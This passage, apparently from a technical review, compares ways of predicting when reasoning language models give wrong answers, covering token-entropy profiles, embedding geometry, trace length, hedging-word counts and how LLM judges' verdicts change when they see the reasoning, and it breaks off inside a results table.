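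In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tracked how uncertainty changes as the trace progresses, because an average over the whole trace cannot show where the model was uncertain. At every token, they computed the entropy of the next-token probabilities; p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token; and a gradient-based estimate of how much the prediction would vary between equally plausible versions of the model.

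They also applied each measure to the answer the model would eventually give, to show how strongly each point in the trace already implied that answer. This produced six series of numbers per trace. They summarised each series by its average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A logistic regression then predicted errors from the 30 resulting features.

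The baseline was Self-Certainty, a single score that measures how far a model's token probabilities are from being evenly spread. The paper also reports the regression fitted on the answer-directed features alone, which allows a nearly nested comparison. The table gives AUROCs on the school problems in GSM8K.

| Model | Self-Certainty | Answer-directed features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.491 | 0.682 | 0.783 |
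| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.566 | 0.675 | 0.758 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 0.689 | 0.755 | 0.807 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (1.5B) | 0.703 | 0.642 | 0.786 |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B) | 0.728 | 0.685 | 0.727 |

How much the trace appears to help depends heavily on what it is compared with. For Qwen 3, adding the trace features to the answer-directed features improves performance by 0.042, but all 30 features together do no better than Self-Certainty, which isn't trained on errors. For Llama 3.1, all 30 features together outperform the answer-directed features by 0.10 and Self-Certainty by 0.29.

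The results were less consistent on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles. Adding the trace features raised the AUROC from 0.669 to 0.799 for Llama 3.1 but lowered it from 0.566 to 0.519 for Qwen 2.5.

On GSM8K, the first 300 tokens gave an AUROC of 0.801 for one model, before many traces would have settled on an answer. But the full profile takes a lot of computation, because the gradient measure needs a backward pass through the model at every token and the answer-directed measures need another. Next-token entropy needs no extra pass once the trace has been generated, and its five features alone gave AUROCs between 0.684 and 0.788 on GSM8K.

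*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in a model's internal activations. Qwen3-8B's activations shifted sharply towards confidence near the end of correct traces but continued to indicate uncertainty in incorrect ones. An incorrect trace can therefore contain signs of doubt even when the final answer is confident. The result is an average over many traces, and the paper did not use it to predict individual errors.

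Confidence measured within a trace may partly reflect the trace's length. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) tested DeepConf, which scores a trace by its lowest average confidence over any 2,048 consecutive tokens. Among traces for the same problem, DeepConf's AUROC was 0.585 on one mathematics benchmark and 0.625 on another. It fell to about chance (0.486 and 0.520) after Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could predict. Mallappa tested only one small model, but Grünefeld and colleagues don't report controlling for length, so it may account for some of their gains too.

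Confidence and explanation are also hard to separate in this work. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained a network called NeuralConf on only the sequence of token confidences, without the text of the reasoning. NeuralConf separated correct from incorrect traces more clearly than the raw sequence did. A gain from such a method shows that the answer's probability summarized the model's confidence poorly, not that the content of the reasoning reveals errors.

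### The geometry of a trace

Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, used the content of the reasoning instead, without access to token probabilities. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 medical and graduate-level science questions without showing the four answer options, and sampled four reasoning traces per question. An embedding model then converted each answer option and every overlapping 30-word stretch of the traces into a list of numbers. Each list can be treated as a point in space, with texts of similar meaning close together.

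The method picks the option closest to the second-last stretch of the traces. If Dⱼ is the average distance to option j, the confidence in the pick is

exp(βD_pick) / Σⱼ exp(βDⱼ)

where β is a negative number fitted on other questions. With β at −25 and distances of 0.30, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.40, the confidence is 0.60.

The baseline was a logistic regression on four other signals, mostly measures of agreement among the sampled answers. Adding the geometric score raised the AUROC by 0.12 to 0.25. For example, Gemini's AUROC on the medical questions rose from 0.577 to 0.826. Controlling for trace length changed the results by at most 0.008.

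The comparison is correctly nested, but it favours geometry. The answer being judged was selected using geometry and was not always the one the model's own traces supported. Agreement among those traces measures support for the model's answer, so it may not help much in judging a different one. That may be why the baseline reached only 0.52 to 0.61.

A second test evaluated the most common answer among the traces instead. Across 18 combinations of benchmark and models, the geometric score's AUROC was a median of 0.060 higher than agreement's. This is stronger evidence that geometry is informative, but the test evaluated the two signals separately, so it does not measure what geometry adds to agreement.

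In the paper's main result, combining signals from four traces beat measuring agreement among eight traces, with a median AUROC of 0.78 against 0.71. However, one of those signals is "coverage", for which a second model suggests possible answers and a third judges whether they include the correct one. A user who doesn't already know the answer couldn't compute this, so the combined score overstates what they could achieve.

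The same study found that geometry added information to the other signals in 16 of the 18 combinations, while the model's stated confidence did so in only 6. The geometric features included agreement among the traces, so the result can't be attributed to geometry alone.

On the graduate science questions, the relation reversed near the end of the trace, where the right option tended to be farther away than the wrong ones. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues attribute this to the model committing to an answer, which makes its closing words resemble whichever option it is about to choose. This explanation is incomplete, because closeness to the chosen option would produce a reversal only if the model chose correctly less often than chance.

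*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) analyzed the path of a model's internal states instead of its text. This path predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for three models, and 0.77 to 0.88 using only the first fifth of the response. These figures are for the path alone, so they don't show how much it adds to confidence. The study had 86 questions with three responses each, and for most questions all three were right or all three were wrong. Much of the score may therefore come from telling easy questions from hard ones, which agreement among responses also does.

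### Which confidence to hold fixed

A reasoning trace can improve error prediction a lot when added to the answer's probability, but very little when added to a better confidence score. The main alternatives to the answer's probability are agreement and stated confidence, a percentage the model gives when asked. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on 17 tasks using three open reasoning models. The table shows average AUROCs, and "both" is the simple average of the two scores.

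| Score | Traces | Mathematics | Science and technology | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

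With two traces in mathematics, adding agreement to stated confidence improves error prediction by 0.108, and adding stated confidence to agreement improves it by 0.136. Using both scores with two traces also works better than using either one alone with eight. The two scores evidently contain different information about errors, so a trace feature that improves on one might only duplicate the other.

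These measures differ just as much in what they require. Answer-token probability and trace entropy can be computed from the original trace, but only with access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Stated confidence can be read from the model's text and adds only a few words to it. Measuring agreement requires generating whole new traces. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models in Althoubi's study used an average of 6,324 tokens per answer, so two answers take about 12,600 tokens and eight take about 50,600.

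A fair baseline is therefore the best confidence score available for the same amount of compute. If only one trace and its token probabilities are available, trace entropy is worth testing against answer-token probability and stated confidence together. If a second trace is available, the baseline is the combined score from two traces. Geometry based on four traces should be compared with agreement and stated confidence from the same four. None of these studies tested whether trace features improve an error predictor that already has answer-token probability, stated confidence and agreement.

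## Do length and wording of the reasoning reveal wrong answers?

Counting the tokens in a reasoning trace, or words such as "maybe" and "wait", takes almost no compute and requires neither an understanding of the reasoning nor access to the model's probabilities. Wrong answers tend to follow longer traces, so even a crude count can predict errors to some extent. However, most studies test such counts on their own and don't measure how much they improve predictions based on confidence scores.

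### Length alongside stated confidence

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning length with the confidence a model states when asked. They tested four reasoning models with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion, all built on Qwen2.5, on ten question sets. Averaged over the questions and three ways of asking for confidence, the AUROC for length was within about 0.03 of that for stated confidence for every model. Althoubi summarises their results for length as 0.62 to 0.79 for the reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models without reasoning training. Length looked weaker in an earlier study by Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, but Devic and colleagues point out that it covered only two models and two datasets, and that fewer than 10% of answers were right on one of the datasets.

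They also combined the two signals. For each set of questions, they rescaled stated confidence and length to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then subtracted length from confidence, so shorter traces scored as safer. Suppose stated confidence averages 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and traces average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000. An answer with 90% confidence and a trace of 6,000 tokens gets +1 for confidence and −1 for length, a total of 0. An answer with 80% confidence and a trace of 2,000 tokens gets 0 for confidence and +1 for length, a total of +1, so it ranks as safer.

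For the 32-billion-parameter models, this sum predicted errors better than either signal alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. The comparison comes close to holding confidence fixed, and the method has no fitted weights, so overfitting cannot explain the gain. This is good evidence that length adds information beyond stated confidence.

Stated confidence is a fairly easy baseline to improve on, though. One of the prompts asked for phrases such as "Highly Likely", so many answers must have shared the same score. A weak second signal can help just by breaking these ties. Del and colleagues found that agreement between two sampled answers also adds a lot to stated confidence. Length might add much less once a user has both.

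### Reasoning training or the kind of question?

Devic and colleagues found that length was a poor signal of accuracy in the base models, and concluded that reasoning training changes the relationship between the two. Althoubi disputes that such training is necessary for length to be a useful signal. On MATH-500, length alone had an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 in all eight models Althoubi tested. The average was 0.872 for the four that reasoned at length and 0.878 for the four that did not. Gemma-3-27B, which Althoubi describes as having had no reasoning training, had the highest value.

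Only the two Gemma models bear directly on the dispute, because the other two non-reasoning models were Qwen3 models that had already been trained to reason and were run with reasoning mode switched off. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found a similar pattern to Gemma's in DeepSeek-V3, a model without a separate reasoning trace, which also wrote longer outputs when it got relational puzzles wrong.

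Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format. Length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on three sets of open-ended mathematics problems, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on two multiple-choice tests. On this account, Devic and colleagues saw modest values because they used mostly knowledge questions, where response length varies little. Lucky guesses lower the maximum possible AUROC on four-option questions, but they can't explain much of the gap on the ten-option test, where that maximum was at least 0.98 for every model.

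The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of format from that of subject, because all three open-ended sets were mathematics and the multiple-choice tests covered science and general knowledge. Mathematics problems may leave more room for extra work when something goes wrong, whatever the answer format. The two studies also don't differ cleanly in format, because the ten datasets Devic and colleagues used included some free-response questions.

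Length predicted errors less well on other benchmarks than on MATH-500. When Althoubi pooled the other four, length's AUROC was lower for all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. The AUROC for agreement among sampled answers also tended to fall, but length had the largest drop in six models and was within 0.003 of the largest in the other two. Overfitting cannot explain length's drop, because length used alone has nothing to fit. Length's highest AUROC, 0.965, still came from one of the four, the competition problems in AMC.

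Part of the trouble is that a long trace means different things on different tests. The table gives figures for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on.

| Benchmark | Average tokens per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 5,251 | 95.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 4,896 | 83.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9,458 | 62.8% |
| AMC | 10,376 | 89.6% |
| AIME | 16,058 | 72.2% |

The model wrote more on AMC than on GPQA-Diamond, yet it was right far more often on AMC. A length cutoff chosen for science questions would therefore flag many correct answers to competition problems as likely errors. None of these figures controls for confidence.

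### Length as a stand-in for difficulty

Hard questions tend to need longer reasoning and produce more errors, which is enough to make length predictive. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions in about 1,000 words each and gets 95 right, then answers 100 hard ones in about 5,000 words each and gets 60 right. If length is unrelated to errors within each group, it will still have an AUROC of 0.75 over all 200 questions, because most of the wrong answers are in the hard group. If the confidence score already reflects which questions are hard, length adds nothing.

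Researchers can test whether length reflects more than a question's difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question. Wang did this for six open reasoning models, using published trace lengths from three tasks. On visual puzzles that require working out how one grid of colours turns into another, failed attempts had traces about 31% longer than successful attempts at the same puzzle. On short questions about physical and social situations, the traces of failed attempts were about 39% longer. Difficulty that all the models share cannot explain these differences.

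On the third task, yes/no questions about relations, failed traces were instead about 27% shorter. But each model made only five to eight errors on this task. Failed model traces were again longer when Wang analysed the models together with a much larger set of human attempts, using one estimate of each question's difficulty for both.

Each model attempted each question once in these data, so the comparison is between different models rather than repeated attempts by one model. A question can be harder for one model than for another, and trace length may partly reflect that. Wang had no confidence scores, so we can't tell from the study whether confidence would have flagged the same failures. Devic and colleagues also report that length remained a strong signal after they adjusted for difficulty.

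### Comparing traces of equal length

*U-Space* tested how well signals other than length identify wrong answers among answers of similar length. For each model and benchmark, it sorted answers into ten groups by token count, calculated AUROCs within each group, and averaged them. The study covered three recent open models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1) and four benchmarks.

The score for length fell from 0.686 to 0.524 because the matching put answers of nearly the same length in each group. The drop shows that the matching worked and is not evidence against length as a sign of wrong answers.

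| Score | All answers | Answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Average token entropy | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.677 | 0.627 |
| Average token confidence (DeepConf) | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| TokUR (uncertainty summed over tokens) | 0.696 | 0.602 |

Scores that average over the trace lost little. TokUR lost the most because it is a sum, which grows with every extra token. The highest entropy also depends on length, because a longer trace has more chances to contain one very uncertain token. This may explain why DeepConf held up here but not in Mallappa's test, which used the lowest confidence in any stretch of the trace instead of the average.

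The matched comparison measures what confidence adds to length, so it gives only indirect evidence of what length adds to confidence. Length and average entropy predicted errors about equally well. If length had merely repeated the information in average entropy, comparing answers of similar length would have removed most of entropy's predictive value, but it removed almost none. The two signals therefore seem to contain largely different information, and an error predictor using both would probably beat one using average entropy alone. *U-Space* did not fit such a predictor.

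A second experiment in the study lengthened traces artificially. Gemma 4 answered 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, with an empty reasoning section. The team then inserted counting sequences ("1, 2, 3, …") of up to 20,000 tokens before the same answer and checked that the model would still have given that answer. Because the answer and its correctness stayed the same, a good error score should have stayed the same too.

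Summed scores rose steadily with the padding. Average scores moved towards the low uncertainty of counting, which made the answer look safer. The study's own measure, taken from the model's internal state at the end of the trace, changed modestly and then levelled off. The experiment didn't test length as an error signal, but a length-based score would have rated the padded answers as riskier. Length is informative only when it results from the model's own work on the problem. If a developer trains a model to be brief, or a user asks for less reasoning, any rule based on length may need refitting.

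### Taking length out of a word count

A count of particular words also needs a control for length, because a longer trace will usually contain more of every kind of word. One such control is residualising, in which researchers fit a line that predicts the count from the length, subtract the predicted count from the actual one, and test whether the remainder, called the residual, predicts errors.

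In a small example, the best-fitting line predicts two hedging words (such as "maybe" or "perhaps") per thousand words.

| Answer | Length in words | Hedging words | Predicted from length | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 1,000 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| B, right | 2,000 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| C, wrong | 3,000 | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| D, wrong | 4,000 | 9 | 8 | +1 |

Each wrong answer contains more hedging words than either right one, so the raw count has an AUROC of 1. The residuals are +1 and −1 in each group, so their AUROC is 0.5. In this example, the count predicts errors only because it correlates with length.

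Althoubi found a similar result with real answers, using ranks instead of raw values. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number of hedging words had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after residualising on length. To check the method, Althoubi residualised length on itself and got exactly 0.5.

This result affects Devic and colleagues' explanation for why length predicts errors, which relies on "forking tokens". These are words, such as "maybe" and "wait", where the model's next-token probabilities are typically spread over several options. After reasoning training, the number of forking tokens in a trace predicted errors well, and even counting only the single most uncertain token worked. But the number of forking tokens also rose closely with length, with a rank correlation above 0.8. Althoubi therefore argues that these counts are only a proxy for length. The correlation is equally compatible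 with the opposite explanation, that length predicts errors because longer traces contain more forking tokens. Deciding between the two requires comparing forking tokens among traces of similar length.

Residualising can also mislead. For Gemma-3-12B, it lowered the AUROC of hedging from 0.467 to 0.148. Ties between traces with no hedging words are a more likely cause than answers being far more often right when they hedge more than their length predicts. If most of a model's traces contain no hedging words, the fitted line still predicts more of them in longer traces. Among traces with none, the longest then has the most negative residual and is ranked least likely to be wrong, so the residual ranks these traces by length in reverse. Length had an AUROC of 0.893 for this model, and reversing that ranking would give 0.107, not far from the 0.148 that Althoubi measured.

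A simpler correction, dividing the number of hedging words by length, left more of the signal. For Qwen3-8B, it gave an AUROC of 0.611, compared with 0.474 under the other correction, so the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of correction. Division can also leave some relation to length in the result. None of these tests held confidence fixed.

### Wording among traces of similar length

Other evidence suggests that hedging is sometimes more than a by-product of length. After controlling for trace length, model and puzzle, Wang found that wrong traces on the visual puzzles contained 0.43 more hedging expressions per thousand characters than right ones (95% interval 0.18 to 0.69).

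On the relational questions, the estimated difference was larger, at 0.82 (interval −0.82 to 2.45). Because there were so few errors on that task, the result is compatible with both no effect and an effect several times as large as on the visual puzzles, so it neither replicates nor contradicts the first finding.

Repetition and vocabulary were related to errors differently on the two tasks. On the relational questions, the share of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong answers, and their vocabulary was less varied. On the visual puzzles, wrong answers had slightly less repetition, though that difference could be due to chance, and a slightly more varied vocabulary. An error predictor trained on one task to treat repetition as a sign of error might gain nothing from it on the other. Explicit self-corrections, such as "scratch that", showed no clear difference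 on either task.

Wang's analysis estimates average differences between right and wrong traces, so it doesn't show how well ranking individual answers by hedging would work. It also didn't include confidence scores. A model that hedges a lot may also be less confident in its answer, and if so, the hedging might add no information beyond the confidence score.

*U-Space* tested a similar feature, the number of different words from a published list of 61 uncertainty markers that appeared in each trace. The AUROCs were 0.559 for Gemma 4, 0.604 for Qwen3.5 and 0.634 for Magistral 1.1. Among traces of similar length, they fell to 0.521, 0.544 and 0.586. The count still carried some information, mainly for Magistral, but less than most of the confidence scores in the same study. The words are also rare. None of them appeared in 77% of Gemma 4's traces, so the count could not separate right from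 wrong answers among those traces.

The team also tried subtracting the number of different words that express certainty, such as "unquestionably" and "conclusive", but this pushed the AUROC below 0.5 for all three models, to between 0.331 and 0.423. Length is part of the reason, because the list of certainty words was much longer and long traces contain more of them. But for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, the AUROC was still only about 0.42 among traces of similar length. Confident vocabulary therefore didn't help identify right answers, and in these two models it was, if anything, more common when the answer was wrong.

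*SELFDOUBT* (2026) proposes using the ratio of hedging to explicit checking, which should depend less on length. The idea is that doubt matters less if the model then verifies the doubtful step. A trace with six expressions of doubt and three checks would have a ratio of 2, and so would a trace twice as long with twelve and six. The method needs only the text of a single trace, so it suits commercial models that don't reveal token probabilities. But these models can also state their confidence, so the ratio's contribution to error prediction would still have to be measured against stated confidence.

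### Nine surface features together

Single features may be weak but still useful in combination. In *CoRA*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression to predict errors from nine kinds of feature: length, number of steps, sentence length, hedging, logical connectives such as "therefore", backtracking words such as "wait", digits, repetition and variety of vocabulary. They used 500 multiple-choice questions from each of three sets and tested the regression on held-out answers.

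The study's main purpose was to introduce a new training method, also called CoRA. It rewards a model for right answers, for reasoning that another model judges to support the answer, and for confidence that doesn't exceed that support. The table compares the AUROCs of the nine features for the original models, versions trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, and versions trained by CoRA.

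| Questions and model | Original | Rewarded for right answers only | CoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Ministral 3 8B | 0.820 | 0.833 | 0.846 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.665 | 0.592 | 0.741 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 2 9B | 0.694 | 0.670 | 0.695 |
| Medicine, Ministral 3 8B | 0.588 | 0.613 | 0.572 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.552 | 0.539 | 0.591 |
| Medicine, Gemma 2 9B | 0.537 | 0.503 | 0.554 |
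| School science, Ministral 3 8B | 0.610 | 0.568 | 0.627 |
| School science, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.495 | 0.542 | 0.581 |
| School science, Gemma 2 9B | 0.560 | 0.489 | 0.503 |

On medicine and science, most results were between 0.50 and 0.60, so the features helped little. A model that misremembers a drug's side effect can write the same short, tidy reasoning as one that remembers it correctly. Results on mathematics were better for every model, although those questions were also multiple-choice. This supports the suspicion that the subject affects Althoubi's results for length at least as much as the answer format does.

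The most striking contrast is for Qwen2.5 on mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.665 before training, 0.592 after training for right answers only, and 0.741 after CoRA. CoRA therefore raised it by 0.076, and training for right answers only lowered it by about as much. With 140 errors before training and 118 after, a difference of 0.076 roughly equals the margin of error if the two estimates are uncorrelated. CoRA made almost no difference for Gemma 2 on the same questions.

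Training also changes which answers are wrong, so a higher AUROC may reflect a different set of mistakes rather than more revealing reasoning. Xiong and colleagues report results for the nine features only as a group, so it is unclear how much of the AUROC comes from length.

The regression included no confidence score, even though the probability of every chosen answer had been calculated, so the results don't show how much its inputs add to confidence in predicting errors.

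### Counts combined with agreement

Of these studies, only Althoubi's combined length and hedging with agreement among eight answers and the answer's log-probability in one error predictor. The predictor's weights, fitted on MATH-500 and on a scale that makes the signals comparable, show how much each signal contributed given the others. Hedging had a weight within 0.04 of zero in seven of the eight models and 0.160 in the other, Qwen3-32B with reasoning on. Agreement had weights between 0.83 and 1.97.

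Length did somewhat better. Its weight favoured shorter traces in seven of the eight models, with values from 0.113 to 0.542, and was almost zero in the eighth. This suggests that length contained some information about MATH-500 errors that agreement and the answer's probability did not, although each weight comes from a single fit without a confidence interval.

The benefit did not carry over to new questions from the other four benchmarks, where the full combination was on average no better than agreement alone. Gemma-3-27B had the largest weight on length and also the largest loss on those benchmarks, with an AUROC 0.039 lower for the combination than for agreement alone. The predictor contained four other signals, so length may not have caused the loss, but we would expect such a loss if a model's long answers were a sign of error on one benchmark and normal on another.

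## Do verifiers judge answers better when they see the reasoning?

Word and token counts don't measure what the reasoning means. A verifier, a model that judges whether another model's answer is correct, can check the reasoning for mistakes. The reasoning might reveal an error that isn't visible in the answer alone, such as a wrong date. It might also make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

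To find out which effect is stronger, researchers run the same verifier twice on the same answers, once with only the question and answer and once with the reasoning as well. Any systematic change in the verdicts then comes from the reasoning. The baseline in this nested comparison is the verifier's judgment from the question and answer alone, not the confidence of the generator (the model that wrote the answer). Reasoning could therefore help a verifier that lacks the generator's confidence but add nothing for one that has it.

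### Ten judges, with and without the reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) made this comparison in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, using ten language models as judges. Three sizes of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 generated the answers. The questions came from two factual datasets (Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts) and two mathematical ones (GSM8K and MATH-500), with 500 from each. Judges had to reply without first working through the problem, saying "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. The study counts "uncertain" as a rejection, so a judge that only becomes more cautious is counted as rejecting more answers.

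The paper reports each type of mistake as a share of all answers, which makes it hard to see how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones. On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% correctly. When the same model judged those answers without the reasoning, it wrongly accepted 38.2% of all answers and wrongly rejected 3.6%. That means it accepted 50% of the wrong answers (38.2/76.8) and 84% of the right ones (19.6/23.2).

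The difference between these two acceptance rates is 0.35. A judge that accepts everything or rejects everything gets 0, and a perfect judge gets 1. For a yes/no verdict, the AUROC is (1 + difference) / 2, so a difference of 0.35 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.67. The table gives the same calculation for all ten judges, before and after they saw Qwen3-8B's reasoning.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
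|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 0.35 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 84% → 94% | 50% → 81% | 0.34 → 0.13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% → 94% | 75% → 80% | 0.20 → 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% → 97% | 77% → 92% | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% → 94% | 58% → 74% | 0.36 → 0.19 |
| GLM-4-32B | 97% → 99% | 61% → 83% | 0.35 → 0.16 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 75% → 85% | 19% → 57% | 0.56 → 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 0.58 → 0.54 |
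| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 0.46 → 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 0.62 → 0.48 |

The difference fell for nine of the ten judges. After reading the reasoning, the seven weaker judges accepted more wrong answers and the three stronger ones accepted fewer. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use the reasoning as evidence, and their best example is DeepSeek-V3.1. Its difference rose by 0.05, but that is about one standard error if the two sets of verdicts are independent, so the rise could be due to chance. On HotpotQA, its difference fell from 0.47 to 0.25.

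Raw accuracy can be misleading. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw the reasoning, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, even though it became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. It accepted 81 fewer wrong answers but rejected 40 more right ones, which raised its accuracy because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the same acceptance rates would lower its accuracy from 81% to 74%.

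### Leniency and discrimination

The difference between acceptance rates still depends somewhat on how lenient a judge is. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, offers a way to separate leniency from discrimination. It assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of correctness, and that the judge accepts the answer if the impression clears some bar. Impressions of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations:

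d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Moving the bar changes both acceptance rates but not d′.

When DeepSeek-V3.1 sees the reasoning on Natural Questions, its d′ falls slightly, from 1.49 to 1.40, so its apparent improvement could be due entirely to stricter judging. d′ also falls from 1.88 to 1.59 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 1.02 to 0.65 for Qwen3-8B. It falls for the other seven judges too, although some of the declines are small. If the bell curves describe Claude's behaviour well, Claude would have done better by judging more strictly without the reasoning. It would then have accepted 67% of right answers while accepting 8% of wrong ones, compared with the 56% of right answers it accepted after reading the reasoning.

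A study of newer judges also found a large change in leniency but no clear change in discrimination. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about medical images, charts and photographs. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers (84 right and 96 wrong) and the explanations. In one condition the judges saw the reasoning it had written with its answer, and in another a justification it had written afterwards.

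When judges saw the original reasoning, they rejected 28.6% of wrong answers on average, down from 42.4% when they saw no explanation. They also rejected fewer right answers, 11.7% instead of 23.3%. The average change in d′, a measure of how well judges distinguish right answers from wrong ones, was between +0.04 and +0.09 depending on the type of explanation, and the confidence intervals included zero. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so it doesn't reflect how many more wrong answers the judges accepted.

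Cai and colleagues also tested whether any extra text would have the same effect. Generic text that didn't address the question made judges slightly stricter, and reasoning borrowed from a different question made all 14 judges much stricter. The leniency therefore seems to come from text that supports the particular answer. Even among wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect", 36% to 39% were accepted when they came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when they came with generic text.

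Explanations seemed to help in one case, which the average doesn't show. When GPT-5.6 Luna saw justifications written after the answers, it rejected more wrong answers (38.5% instead of 28.1%) and fewer right ones (16.7% instead of 22.6%). But with 180 answers the margins of error are wide, and on a separate set of questions explanations did make this judge more lenient.

Neither study gave the judges the generator's confidence or compared their verdicts with it, so what the verdicts add to confidence remains unmeasured.

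### When most answers are right

On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the weak judges scored much higher when they saw the reasoning, but Qwen3-8B also accepted more wrong answers. It accepted 469 of the 470 right answers and 26 of the 30 wrong ones, compared with 358 and 12 without the reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, but a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 94.0%. The difference between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers fell from 0.36 to 0.13, much as it did on Natural Questions.

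To remove this effect, Tu and colleagues also tested six judges on 70 right and 70 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, so a judge that accepted every answer would score 50%.

| Judge | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58.6% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.7% | 90.0% |
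| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.6% | 62.1% |

Accuracy fell for five of the six judges when they saw the reasoning, though the changes for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude amount to only two or three answers. Llama 3.1 8B improved, but its accuracy without the reasoning had been close to chance. GPT-4o had little room to improve because it was already right about almost every answer.

The balanced accuracy shows whether the verdicts help tell right answers from wrong ones. It isn't the accuracy a user would experience, because a model's answers are rarely half right and half wrong in ordinary use.

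### Fluent reasoning for wrong answers

DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled even the strongest judges. The model got 46.4% of its answers to Natural Questions right. When judges saw its reasoning for these answers, GPT-4o's difference fell from 0.77 to 0.09, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.80 to 0.15. GPT-4o accepted 87% of the wrong answers with the reasoning, up from 17% without it. With the reasoning, all six judges in this test, including DeepSeek-V3.1 itself, had differences between 0.01 and 0.15.

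Tu and colleagues suggest that the collapse occurs because DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. They didn't test this directly, and the collapse is so much worse than with Qwen3's reasoning that the cause should be studied further. If they are right, how often one model's reasoning misleads a judge is a poor predictor of how often another's will.

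Whether the judge had written the answer itself made little difference to its accuracy. Qwen3-8B was 63.2% accurate when it judged an answer immediately after producing it, and 63.3% accurate as a separate judge reading the same kind of reasoning.

In another experiment, Tu and colleagues changed Qwen3-8B's reasoning but kept its answers the same. They added four true but irrelevant statements to the start or end of the reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They then replaced some or all of these with false versions, such as an orbit of 100 days. The table shows the share of answers each judge accepted on a set of questions where 44.8% of the answers were right.

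| Judge | No reasoning | Original reasoning | True statements at start | True statements at end | False statements at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

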